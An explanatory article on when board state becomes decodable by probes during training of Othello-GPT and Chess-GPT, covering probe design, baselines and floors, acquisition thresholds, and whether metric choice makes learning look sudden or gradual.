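# When board state becomes decodable during the training of Othello and chess transformers

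## Othello and chess transformers and the boards inside them

Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT are small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Othello-GPT learns to predict the next move in written records of Othello games, and Chess-GPT the next character in written records of chess games. Neither is given the board or the rules. After training, however, a simple classifier can recover the contents of each square almost without error from the network's internal numbers.

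How the readable board develops during training is less well understood. The network starts with random weights, which training adjusts slightly with each batch of games. Researchers can ask when the board becomes readable, and whether this happens gradually or in bursts. They can also ask whether some facts, such as which squares hold a disc, become readable before others, such as whose disc it is or which discs have just changed colour. To follow the evidence, a reader needs to know the rules of Othello, two ways of writing down chess moves, and what it means to read a board out of a network.

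### Othello in two moves

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board with a shared stock of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The columns are A to H from left to right, and the rows are 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4.

Black moves first in Othello. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of enemy discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this "outflanking". The player then flips every outflanked disc. Lines can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and under the United States Othello Association's *Tournament Rules* a move that outflanks discs in several directions flips all of them. A player who cannot outflank any discs passes.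 Discs never move or leave the board, so an occupied square stays occupied, though its disc may change colour many times.

Black has four possible openings: C4, D3, E6 and F5. If Black plays F5, the white disc on E5 is caught between black discs on D5 and F5, so it turns black. White answers with F6 and now holds both ends of the diagonal D4–E5–F6, so E5 turns white again.

E5 has changed colour twice in two moves, but the game record, "F5 F6", does not mention it. A reader has to work out its colour from where the moves were played.

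### Two ways to write a chess game

Chess pieces move, but they keep their colour and, except for promoted pawns, their type. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the move history of a chess game shows fairly directly that a black knight is on D4, whereas an Othello disc placed on E5 three moves ago may have changed colour since.

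The notation also affects what a chess network has to work out. Chess-GPT learns from PGN, the usual text format for game records, in which a game might begin "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The format's specification, *PGN-Standard*, puts a number and a full stop before each White move. A move is written as a capital letter for the piece (N for knight, nothing for a pawn) followed by the square where it lands. An "x" marks a capture, and "O-O" means castling on the king's side. The square a piece came from is included, in whole or in part, only when two pieces of the same type could reach the same destination, except that a pawn capture always includes the letter of the column the pawn came from.

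In UCI, a protocol chess programs use to exchange moves, a move is instead written as its starting and ending squares, with no piece letter, so the same opening becomes "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3". According to the protocol text, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, White's short castling is "e1g1" and a promotion adds one letter, as in "e7e8q".

PGN gives the type of the moving piece but usually not the square it left, so a network that reads "Nf3" needs the knights' positions to determine which square was just emptied. UCI gives both squares but not the piece, so the network has to track which piece stood on the starting square. A chess result obtained with one notation may therefore not hold for the other, especially a result about when piece identity becomes decodable.

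Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, used the UCI move format to test whether a trained transformer tracks the pieces on the board. They gave the network the start of a game followed by a single square, say f1, where a bishop stood. The network then had to predict the square where that piece would land. If it predicts g1, which no bishop can reach from f1, it is probably not tracking which piece is there. With enough training games, their networks tracked pieces and predicted legal moves with high accuracy. This test examines only the network's predictions, and the Othello work began as an attempt to study the same ability inside the network.

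### Training on move lists

Li, Hopkins and colleagues built the original Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It has 8 layers, uses vectors of 512 numbers and has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes a later port of the model that adds a token for passing and has 25.3 million parameters, which is tiny compared with most language models.

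Training works as follows. The network takes in the first moves of a game and gives a probability to every token as the next one. The loss for a game with moves $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the sum

$$-\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is large whenever the move that actually came next had received a low probability. Gradient descent then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Nothing in the formula refers to a board.

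The choice of training games affects what a network needs to learn. Li and colleagues trained one network on human championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games, in which both sides play random legal moves. If the next move is drawn at random from $n$ legal ones, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of $1/n$. Knowing strategy does not help, and to minimize the loss the network must distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, which depends on the position. The network trained on synthetic games comes close to this ideal. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found that, in the games he examined, legal moves had nearly equal log probabilities of about −2 and illegal moves about −11, or roughly 14 per cent each against less than 0.002 per cent.

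During such a run, the researchers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is the complete network as it was at that point in training, so they can run any experiment on it that they would run on the finished network.

### Reading the residual stream

Inside the transformer, every move in the list has its own vector, the residual stream at that position. It starts as a learned code for the move. Each layer then makes two additions to it: attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, processes what has arrived. In the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, with $l$ for the layer,

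$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_h \text{Att}_h(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

The vector at move 20 is therefore the sum of everything the layers so far have computed about the first 20 moves. If the network computes the board state, this vector is the natural place to look for it.

A probe is a separate classifier that learns to predict the board from the network's residual stream. To train one, researchers freeze the network, run many games through it, and store the residual stream vector $x$ after each move together with the true board. A linear probe computes $\text{softmax}(Wx)$, where $W$ contains three directions for each square, one per possible state, and predicts the state whose direction best matches $x$. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes this probe as 64 independent three-way classifiers. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, $\text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2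 x))$, so it can combine parts of the vector in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

Nanda points out that a sufficiently powerful probe could extract only the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself, in which case its high score would reflect the probe's computation rather than the model's. A linear probe is far less able to do this, but its score still needs a baseline, such as the accuracy available from a record of who played where.

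### Before and after training

Li and colleagues first tested whether the network predicted legal moves. At each step of games it had not trained on, they took its most probable next move and counted how often that move was illegal. The error rate was 93.29 per cent with random weights, 0.01 per cent after training on synthetic games, and 5.17 per cent after training on championship games. Memory for whole games cannot explain this. When the team removed a quarter of the game tree from the training set, by dropping every game that began with one particular opening move, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

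The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. On the network trained on synthetic games, a nonlinear probe reached its lowest error, 1.7 per cent of squares, after the seventh layer. The same kind of probe at the same layer of a network with random weights was wrong on 26.2 per cent. That is still better than the 47 per cent error from always answering "empty", because even random weights pass on some information about which moves occurred. Linear probes did badly on the trained network, with an error of at least 20 per cent at every layer, compared with 27 to 29 per cent on random weights.

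Li and colleagues edited the information that the probe detects to test whether the network uses it. They changed the residual stream by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output for one chosen square switched colour, then ran the remaining layers. They compared the network's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the edited board and counted false inclusions and omissions. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score that the network uses the information, because editing something that later layers ignored would not change the predicted moves.

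The linear probes had performed poorly, and the team concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda found a simpler explanation. He noticed neurons that responded to a pattern of colours on one player's turns and to the reverse pattern on the other's. Because the network predicts moves for both sides, the useful labels for each square are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

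The short game from above shows how different the two sets of labels are.

| Position | To move | D5 | E5 | F5 | F6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | black, mine | white, yours | empty | empty |
| After Black F5 | White | black, yours | black, yours | black, yours | empty |
| After White F6 | Black | black, mine | white, yours | black, mine | white, yours |

E5 flips on both moves, and its relative label is "yours" after each. D5 never flips, and its label changes from "yours" after the first move to "mine" after the second. This pattern holds as long as nobody passes. A disc that flips belonged to the mover's opponent before the move and belongs to the next player's opponent after it, so it is "yours" both times. Every other disc already on the board keeps its color but switches labels because it is now the other player's turn.

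This also explains why the linear probes failed. Let $r$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $s$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then the absolute colour, with +1 for black, is the product $r \times s$. No weighted sum of $r$ and $s$ equals that product in all four cases, so a linear probe cannot compute the absolute colour from them, even if the vector encodes both linearly. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe had learned to do this.

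Nanda and colleagues tested the idea systematically on Li's trained network. Their linear probes stayed at about 75 per cent accuracy with black and white labels, but with relative labels accuracy climbed through the layers from 90.9 per cent to a peak of 99.6 per cent. Edits also became simpler, because the team could replace gradient descent with adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. The predicted moves then matched the altered board with 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors compared with 2.73.

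Other researchers have since obtained similar numbers. On Li's released network, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured linear accuracies of 74.5 per cent for absolute labels and 98.6 per cent for relative labels. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also removed the probe's directions from the activations. A new linear probe trained on what remained was 33 per cent accurate, no better than random guessing among three classes. The network apparently has no second linear copy of the board at that layer.

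These results come from fully trained networks, with untrained ones as a control. When the literature discusses "when" the board appears, it usually means depth in the network or progress through a game, rather than training time. The rise from 90.9 to 99.6 per cent occurs across layers during a single pass through a trained network, and a fact that becomes readable in an early layer need not have become readable early in training. Within a game, Li and colleagues found that modest nonlinear probes read a square best when it had been in its current state for some time, but not too long. They plotted these results in a format taken from work by McGrath and colleagues on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, but replaced the training-time axis with probe size.

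Published probe accuracies for untrained networks also disagree. Li's linear probes classified more than 70 per cent of squares correctly on random weights. Nanda and colleagues list 34 to 37 per cent for their random network, which is less than a constant answer of "empty" would score on Li's data. The two teams presumably trained or scored this baseline differently, so the first and last points of a curve over training cannot be taken from different papers.

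Li's experiment gives comparable error rates for the start and end of training, 26.2 per cent and 1.7 per cent. Between those points, the error could have fallen steadily, dropped suddenly after a long plateau, or fallen in steps, with empty squares becoming decodable first and disc colours much later. Only probes on the intermediate checkpoints can show which of these happened.

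## How a probe accuracy curve is measured and what counts as above the floor

A probe accuracy curve shows how accurately a probe decodes the board state at successive training checkpoints. Each checkpoint is probed in the same way as a finished network. Interpreting the curve is harder than measuring it, because a probe can classify about 80 per cent of Othello squares correctly without the network computing any flips.

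### From checkpoints to a curve

Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely a curve can show when board state becomes decodable. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) followed chess concepts over a million-step training run, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. AlphaZero receives the board as input, so the paper tracked concepts derived from the piece positions, such as the mobility of each side's pieces. Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT have to learn to represent the positions, possibly very early in training. Doubling the step count from one checkpoint to the next (250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on) covers early training closely without storing many checkpoints.

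Researchers run the same games through each frozen checkpoint and store the residual stream at a chosen layer. *From States to Dynamics* probes the trained Othello-GPT after layer 5, where accuracy is high. At an early checkpoint, the board may be easiest to decode from a different layer, so a curve taken from layer 5 alone could rise merely because the information had moved there. McGrath and colleagues avoided this by probing across layers as well as checkpoints. Researchers who report only the best layer at each checkpoint should choose it on games not used for the final score, or layers that score well by chance will inflate the curve. Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* uses 60 per cent of the games to fit probes, 20 per cent to choose among layers and 20 per cent for the final score.

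A rules engine, a program that replays the moves, supplies the correct board. Nanda and colleagues assign "mine" and "yours" by whether the move number is odd or even. A pass in Othello breaks the alternation of turns, so this rule swaps the two labels until the next pass. It is safer to let the engine track whose turn it is.

Each checkpoint needs a newly trained probe. Reusing the probe from the finished network would only test whether the early network already stores the board along the same directions, not whether the board can be decoded at all. The training procedure has to stay the same for every probe because it affects accuracy. Nanda and colleagues train until the loss on 512 validation games stops improving, which takes about 100,000 samples. Garg fits each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square and treats the accuracies as lower bounds. A weak early representation may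 need more data to decode than a stronger later one, so it is worth repeating a few early measurements with twice as many games.

The probe is scored on games that neither it nor the network has trained on. Each game should go entirely into either the probe's training set or its test set, because most squares stay the same from one position to the next. Li and colleagues instead split individual pairs of activations and square states at random, which can put neighbouring positions from one game in both sets. This probably makes little difference to a linear probe with plenty of data, but it is easy to avoid.

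### Where in a chess move to take the reading

In Othello the board is definite after every token, but Chess-GPT reads single characters. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) point out that the correct board is unclear partway through a move, for example at the "f" in "Nf3", and that linear probes find little board information at some characters. They therefore read the network only at the full stop after each move number. At the full stop in "2.", both players have completed their first moves and White is about to play.

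In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) probe networks trained on UCI notation at the last token of each move, which is the destination square or the promotion letter.

Reading only at full stops leaves out every position with Black to move, so "mine" always means White, and relative and absolute labels are the same. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) covers both sides by training one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's. Balogh and Jelasity use a single set of probes with absolute labels for all moves. These are slightly different tasks, so a series of checkpoints should use the same one throughout.

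### What each probe has to predict

The order in which facts become readable depends on how researchers define them, and on how often each answer occurs.

| Target | Question for each square | How common the answers are |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy (Othello) | Is there a disc here? | 53% yes, 47% no, averaged over moves 1 to 59 |
| Owner (Othello) | On an occupied square, is the disc mine or yours? | Fairly even, tilted towards "yours" |
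| Flipped (Othello) | Did this disc change colour on the latest move? | Yes for at least one square per move, usually only a few |
| Piece class (chess) | Empty, or which of six piece types in which colour? | 50% empty at the start, more after captures; each king 1.6% |
| Attacked (chess) | Could an enemy piece capture here on its next move? | 12.5% yes in the starting position |

The occupancy figures follow from the rules. The board holds $4 + t$ discs after $t$ moves, so an average of 34 of the 64 squares are occupied over the first 59 moves. Within a single game, the board goes from nearly empty to nearly full. The owner label is more often "yours" because the player who just moved has gained discs.

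Attacked squares need the most careful definition. In the starting position, Black could capture on any of the eight squares of the sixth row if a white piece stood there. A rules engine may also count the squares where Black's pieces protect one another, which raises the total from 8 to 22. Another choice is whether to count squares attacked by pinned pieces, which cannot legally move without exposing their king. Karvonen and colleagues describe attacked squares only as those the opponent threatens. Anyone comparing attacked squares with another target should say which count the engine produced.

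A probe can score high on plain accuracy by always predicting the most common label. Suppose a move flips 2 discs, leaving 62 squares unflipped. A probe that predicts "not flipped" everywhere gets 62 of the 64 squares right, the same score as a probe that finds both flipped discs but wrongly marks two other squares as flipped.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 for "flipped" |
|---|---|---|---|
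| Always predicts "not flipped" | 96.9% | 50% | 0 |
| Finds both flips, with two false alarms | 96.9% | 98.4% | 0.67 |

The first probe has extracted nothing from the network, yet the two have the same accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. F1 combines precision, the share of squares marked "flipped" that really were, with recall, the share of real flips that the probe found:

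$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Nanda and colleagues report F1 for flipped squares for this reason. F1 penalizes false positives, but its value depends on how rare the class is, so probes with equal F1 scores for flipped and attacked squares may not be equally good. Balanced accuracy is easier to compare between targets because a constant guess always scores one divided by the number of classes, which is 50 per cent for flips and 7.7 per cent for the 13 chess classes.

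Empty squares cause the same problem in chess. Balogh and Jelasity trained a network on 500,000 random games, and their probe classified 84 per cent of squares correctly. It was right only 60 per cent of the time on squares that held a piece or where it predicted one. Late in games, the probes got steadily worse at locating pieces, but overall accuracy stayed high because captures had emptied much of the board. Giving occupied squares up to 20 times more weight during probe training helped only slightly.

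### What the move record already gives away

The simplest baseline for the whole Othello board is to guess "empty" for every square. Li and colleagues give a figure of 52.95 per cent for this guess, and a footnote gives its error rate as 47 per cent. The footnote seems to have swapped accuracy and error. On average, 30 of the 64 squares are empty, so the guess is right 47 per cent of the time and wrong 53 per cent, and the 52.95 figure appears in a passage about error rates. Garg measured a similar accuracy, 0.46, on random games. An Othello curve should therefore be compared with a floor of about 0.46.

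Garg builds much more demanding baselines by training ordinary classifiers to predict the board only from simple facts about the move list, chosen to leave out the computation of interest. The floor is the best accuracy these classifiers reach. For Othello, Garg uses three sets of facts, each including the one before, and none of them involves simulating a flip.

| Information available | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
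|---|---|---|
| None (always "empty") | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also which player used the square, if within the last four moves, and its distance from the latest move | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also who played on the square, and how long ago | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on trained Othello-GPT | 0.745 | 0.986 |

Nanda and colleagues used a different method and got nearly the same value as the 0.62. They tabulated the most common state of each square at each move in 60,000 games, and always guessing that state gave 61.8 per cent accuracy.

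The most informative set of facts is the placement record, which describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. From this record, the classifier correctly identifies every empty square, which is 46 per cent of all squares, and the owner of about 65 per cent of the occupied ones. The floor is therefore $0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.65 \approx 0.81$.

A raw accuracy curve can therefore rise a long way even if the network doesn't track flips. A probe that identified exactly which squares were occupied but guessed their owners at random would already score about 0.73. Assigning each disc to the player who placed it would raise the score to 0.81, almost two thirds of the way from 0.46 to a perfect score. Real training runs may not pass through these stages, but a rise to 0.8 cannot by itself show that a network has started to track flips.

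Garg's remedy is to measure progress from the floor. When the input fully determines the answer, as the moves determine an Othello board, the headroom share is

$$\text{headroom share} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

If a probe classifies squares with a raw accuracy of 0.90 and the floor is 0.81, it achieves $0.09 / 0.19 = 0.47$ of the possible improvement over the floor. It has therefore recovered less than half of what flips add to the placement record.

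For the finished network, the headroom share is 0.92 with relative labels. With absolute (black and white) labels, the linear probe scores below its floor, and the share is −0.30. Some of the floor classifiers are nonlinear, which could make the comparison with a linear probe unfair. When Garg used only linear classifiers, the floors fell slightly, to 0.76 and 0.80, and the shares were −0.07 for absolute labels and 0.93 for relative ones. Garg also found that adding the activations to the placement record raised a linear probe's accuracy by 18 percentage points for relative labels and did not raise it for absolute ones.

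These floors are estimates and could be too low. A better classifier, or a feature that approximated flipping, would raise them and reduce every headroom share.

Each target also needs its own floor. The placement record fully determines occupancy, so a floor based on it would be 1, and no probe could score above it. A more useful floor for occupancy would use only what is available before the network combines information from different moves. Nanda and colleagues' occupancy probe was right 76.8 per cent of the time on the vectors that enter the trained network's first layer, before attention has brought in earlier moves. For flips, the floor should include the latest move and the placement record, since a disc next to the latest move is much more likely to be flipped than one in a far corner.

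In chess, much of the board can be guessed from how far the game has gone, because many pieces have not moved yet. Karvonen and colleagues therefore do not score pieces that are still on their starting squares. They tested the effect of this choice with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many rarely active features, after the first layer of Chess-GPT, where linear probes find very little board information. The F1 for reconstructing the board was 0.01 without these pieces and 0.52 with them, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of a partly formed board representation.

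### Random weights as a control

The checkpoint saved before the first training step has random weights, so it serves as a control for the rest of the probe accuracy curve. It has the same architecture as every later checkpoint and is probed with the same recipe.

A checkpoint must beat random weights, but this test can be too easy. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes reached 74 per cent accuracy on random weights, while the placement record alone allows 80 per cent. A checkpoint at 78 per cent would therefore beat the control without showing that the model tracks flips.

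For other targets, the random-weight control scores higher. On a random-weight copy of Chess-GPT, Karvonen and colleagues' linear probes reached an F1 of 0.82 for attacked squares but only 0.26 for piece positions. Someone comparing raw scores at an early checkpoint could conclude that the network learns attacks before pieces, when it has learned neither. Headroom should be measured from the floor from simple facts or the score on random weights, whichever is higher.

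### Deciding when a target has been acquired

To order targets by when they become decodable, researchers have to reduce each curve to a single point in training. Studies of word learning in language models do this in several ways.

*Probing Across Time* (2021) tracks linguistic and factual knowledge in the language model RoBERTa and counts the training updates needed to reach 90, 95 or 97 per cent of the best score. This measure has no floor, so it fails for rare targets. If a probe for whether a disc was flipped ends at 99.5 per cent accuracy, 90 per cent of its best score is 89.6 per cent, and always predicting "not flipped" already exceeds that before training starts.

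In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen measure a model's surprisal for a word at each checkpoint and fit an S-shaped curve. They count the word as learned once the curve is halfway between a random-guessing baseline and the model's best value. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) also uses a threshold on a fitted curve. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) rescales each word's curve to the fraction of improvement remaining, so that words with different start and end points can be compared.

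A board target can count as acquired at the first checkpoint where a probe recovers at least half the headroom on unseen games, provided it also does so at the next two checkpoints. For the Othello board with relative labels and the placement floor, the threshold is a raw accuracy of 0.905. For flipped and attacked squares, both the score and the floor should be in balanced accuracy. This definition makes acquisition dates comparable between targets, but it has weaknesses.

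The choice of floor can determine the result. If the floor for the Othello board uses only move number and square position, it is 0.62, and the halfway point between it and perfect accuracy is 0.81. A record of where discs were placed, ignoring all flips, also reaches 0.81, so a network could count as having acquired the board without computing any flips. Researchers need to fix the floor before they look at the curves, and preferably report the acquisition dates under several floors.

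A threshold also assumes that the curve rises more or less steadily. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) finds that several measures of word knowledge don't rise this way, and instead dates learning to the point where the measure stabilizes. That would be a poor replacement for a threshold here, because the curve of a target that the network never learns is stable from the start. Requiring the score to stay above the threshold for two more checkpoints excludes brief spikes, but it doesn't handle a target that the network learns and later loses.

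Fitting a smooth curve first reduces noise, but it can hide a plateau. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that word-learning curves tend to level off where the model has learned only how frequent each word is, then improve again. A single S-curve fitted these badly, so the paper uses two joined together. A board curve might similarly level off at the placement floor, and a single S-curve would then put the halfway point at the wrong step. It is safer to use the measured points and report acquisition as an interval of training steps. If a target is below the threshold at step 2,000 and above it at step 4,000, the network acquired it somewhere in between, and the order of two targets with the same interval is unknown.

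Because accuracy is averaged over squares, a probe could get halfway from the floor to perfect accuracy by decoding half the squares perfectly and the rest no better than the floor, or by decoding every square moderately well. Separate curves for discs that have flipped once, twice or more often would distinguish these cases. With a stricter score, such as whole-board accuracy, the same network's board state would count as decodable later in training.

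Finally, one training run may not be typical. *Language acquisition* (2023) trained GPT-2 models from 48 random starting points and tested them every 100 steps on 96 linguistic tasks. All the models learned 64 of the tasks, in largely the same order (the correlation between models was 0.74). With only a handful of board targets, two that become decodable at nearly the same time could easily swap order between runs, so a claim about their order needs several runs and a count of how many agreed.

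## Why the same training run can look smooth or sudden

An acquisition date marks when a fact about the board became decodable. How quickly it became decodable is harder to establish, because the same training run can look gradual or sudden depending on the metric, the squares and positions averaged, the time axis and the spacing of the checkpoints.

A rise in decodability is a burst if it takes a small share of training and stays that short when researchers change the metric and add checkpoints. They need to set the cutoff in advance. One workable rule is that the middle half of the rise, from a quarter to three quarters of the total gain, must fit within 5 per cent of the training steps. A rise is gradual if its middle half takes longer and several checkpoints have intermediate scores. If two reasonable metrics disagree, it remains unclear whether the rise is a burst or gradual.

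Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, use a formula to find where a breakthrough starts. For a metric $f$ and a window of $\Delta$ steps, it picks

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \; [f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)],$$

the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply. Every curve has such a point, even a very smooth one. The formula can therefore date a burst, but it cannot establish that there was one.

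### Single squares and whole boards

Per-square accuracy is the share of squares that a probe classifies correctly. Whole-board accuracy is the share of positions in which it gets all 64 right. If errors on different squares were independent, a per-square accuracy of $p$ would give a whole-board accuracy of $p^{64}$.

| Per-square accuracy | Wrong squares per board, on average | Whole-board accuracy if errors are independent |
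|---|---|---|
| 0.81 (placement floor) | 12.2 | about 0.000001 |
| 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.999 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Steady improvement in per-square accuracy can look like a burst when measured only by whole-board accuracy. Suppose per-square accuracy climbed in a straight line from 0.46, the score for always answering "empty", to 1 over a training run. Whole-board accuracy would stay near zero for most of the run, then rise from 25 to 75 per cent within about 3 per cent of the steps, near the end.

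Real per-square accuracy curves usually flatten as they approach 100 per cent, which makes whole-board accuracy rise more gradually. If the per-square error were 10 per cent at step 1,000 and halved with every doubling of the steps, whole-board accuracy would be 4 per cent at step 2,000, 45 per cent at step 8,000 and 82 per cent at step 32,000. Per-square accuracy would have made most of its gain before step 1,000, so whole-board accuracy would rise more slowly in this example.

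### Do errors really occur independently?

*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) reports both kinds of accuracy for the same models, so its results can test the formula. The benchmark uses 10 million human chess games. After each move, a model has to give 75 labels, 64 for the contents of the squares and 11 for other information such as castling rights and move counters.

Walker and Lyons train these models directly on the 75 labels, with the correct position as the target after every move. Unlike Chess-GPT, the models do not predict moves, and they are scored without a probe. The benchmark therefore does not show when Chess-GPT's board becomes decodable, but it does show how errors on single labels add up to errors on whole positions.

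The table gives validation results for the best transformer of each size after one pass through the training games. The last column is label accuracy raised to the 75th power.

| Transformer | Labels right | Positions wholly right | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3.1 million parameters | 95.61% | 26.02% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 7.8 million | 99.22% | 67.15% | 56% |
| 4 layers, 18 million | 99.97% | 98.15% | 98% |
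| 6 layers, 37 million | 99.99% | 99.51% | 99% |

The smallest transformer makes 3.3 errors per position on average, but about a quarter of positions have none and the rest average 4.4. If errors were independent and all labels equally difficult, only about 3 per cent of positions would have no errors, an eighth of the actual share. Differences in difficulty between labels cannot explain the gap, because with independent errors they would lower the share of perfect positions further. The errors must therefore cluster in certain positions.

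Many of those positions probably come late in the game. Walker and Lyons also tested their largest models on games of random legal moves and split the results by the number of moves played, counting each player's move separately. For the six-layer transformer, now trained for four passes, assuming independence works well within most of these groups.

| Moves played | Labels right | Positions wholly right | Prediction from independence |
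|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 99.85% | 89.75% | 89% |
| 160–180 | 99.68% | 79.95% | 79% |
| 240–260 | 99.56% | 72.82% | 72% |
| 320–340 | 98.69% | 37.61% | 37% |
| 400–420 | 96.04% | 0.04% | 5% |
| All positions | 99.33% | 72.93% | 60% |

Most of the clustering in the bottom row comes from mixing easy early positions with hard late ones. After 400 moves the deviation goes the other way, and almost no position has every label right. A single label that is nearly always wrong would cause this. The move counter is a likely candidate because human games rarely last long enough for the model to learn its higher values.

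The smaller transformers, tested on human games, may behave differently. Othello errors may also cluster because a network that misses one line of flips gets several squares wrong at once. Still, a whole-board curve over training should be split by move number. Early positions become perfect much sooner than late ones, so a pooled curve starts rising early and climbs more slowly than the curve for either group.

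### The argument over harsh metrics

The same arithmetic appears in a dispute over reports of "emergent abilities", where small language models fail a task almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the choice of metric produces most of these jumps. Suppose the probability $p$ of getting one token right improves smoothly as models grow. If a task requires $L$ correct tokens in a row, accuracy is roughly $p^L$, which stays near zero and then rises steeply. Schaeffer et al. acknowledge in a footnote that token errors are not independent, but find that the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

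"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make improvement look sudden, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Scores on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size when every digit had to be right, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens. On larger test sets, the small models scored above chance, where earlier tests had recorded zero. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

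If errors on the 64 squares were independent, a probe with a per-square accuracy of 0.90 would decode the whole board correctly in about one position in 850. A test on 500 positions would probably find none, so whole-board accuracy would appear to rise from zero at some later checkpoint.

The main reply is that the harsh metric is often the one that matters. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of 15 + 23, where 37 is no more useful than any other wrong answer. He adds that some tasks still show a jump under a softer metric, such as transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) argues that reasoning often requires every step to succeed, and that even if each step improves predictably, people may not know beforehand how to break the task into steps.

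This reply is a better argument that jumps matter in practice than that learning is sudden. Whole-board accuracy is the right measure of whether a network can supply a complete board, but a jump in it is weak evidence that the network's representation changed abruptly.

Better evidence comes from following models through training with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) evaluated checkpoints of three language models on multiple-choice exams. Accuracy stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The probability the models gave the correct answer followed the same pattern, so the threshold did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. A third measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), began to improve earlier, though the team points out that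 this need not mean better answers. After the threshold the climb was gradual, so the exams are an example of a late start, which is easy to confuse with a burst.

Chen and colleagues present stronger evidence of a sudden change. They trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and found a steep drop in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000, about 3 per cent of the 300,000 steps they analysed. At the start of the drop, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, and scores on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards. The pattern appeared in all three runs. It remained when they used continuous metrics and when they plotted the results against the overall size of the weights instead of training steps. When they suppressed this type of attention during training, the model did not develop these grammatical abilities.

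Per-square accuracy counts only whether the probe ranks the correct state first. If that state's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51 in a choice between "mine" and "yours", the answer changes from wrong to right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes more generally how a smooth score becomes a jump when it has to pass a threshold. Averaging over thousands of positions softens the jump but does not remove it if many squares cross the threshold together. If a burst in per-square accuracy reflects a sudden change in the probe's probabilities, it should also appear in the probe's cross-entropy, the average negative log probability it gives to the correct state.

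### Jumps that disappear in an average

A soft metric can also hide sudden changes. A model's average loss usually falls steadily even when individual capabilities change sharply (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns separate skills one at a time, starting with those it uses most often. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, the many small jumps add up to a smooth loss curve.

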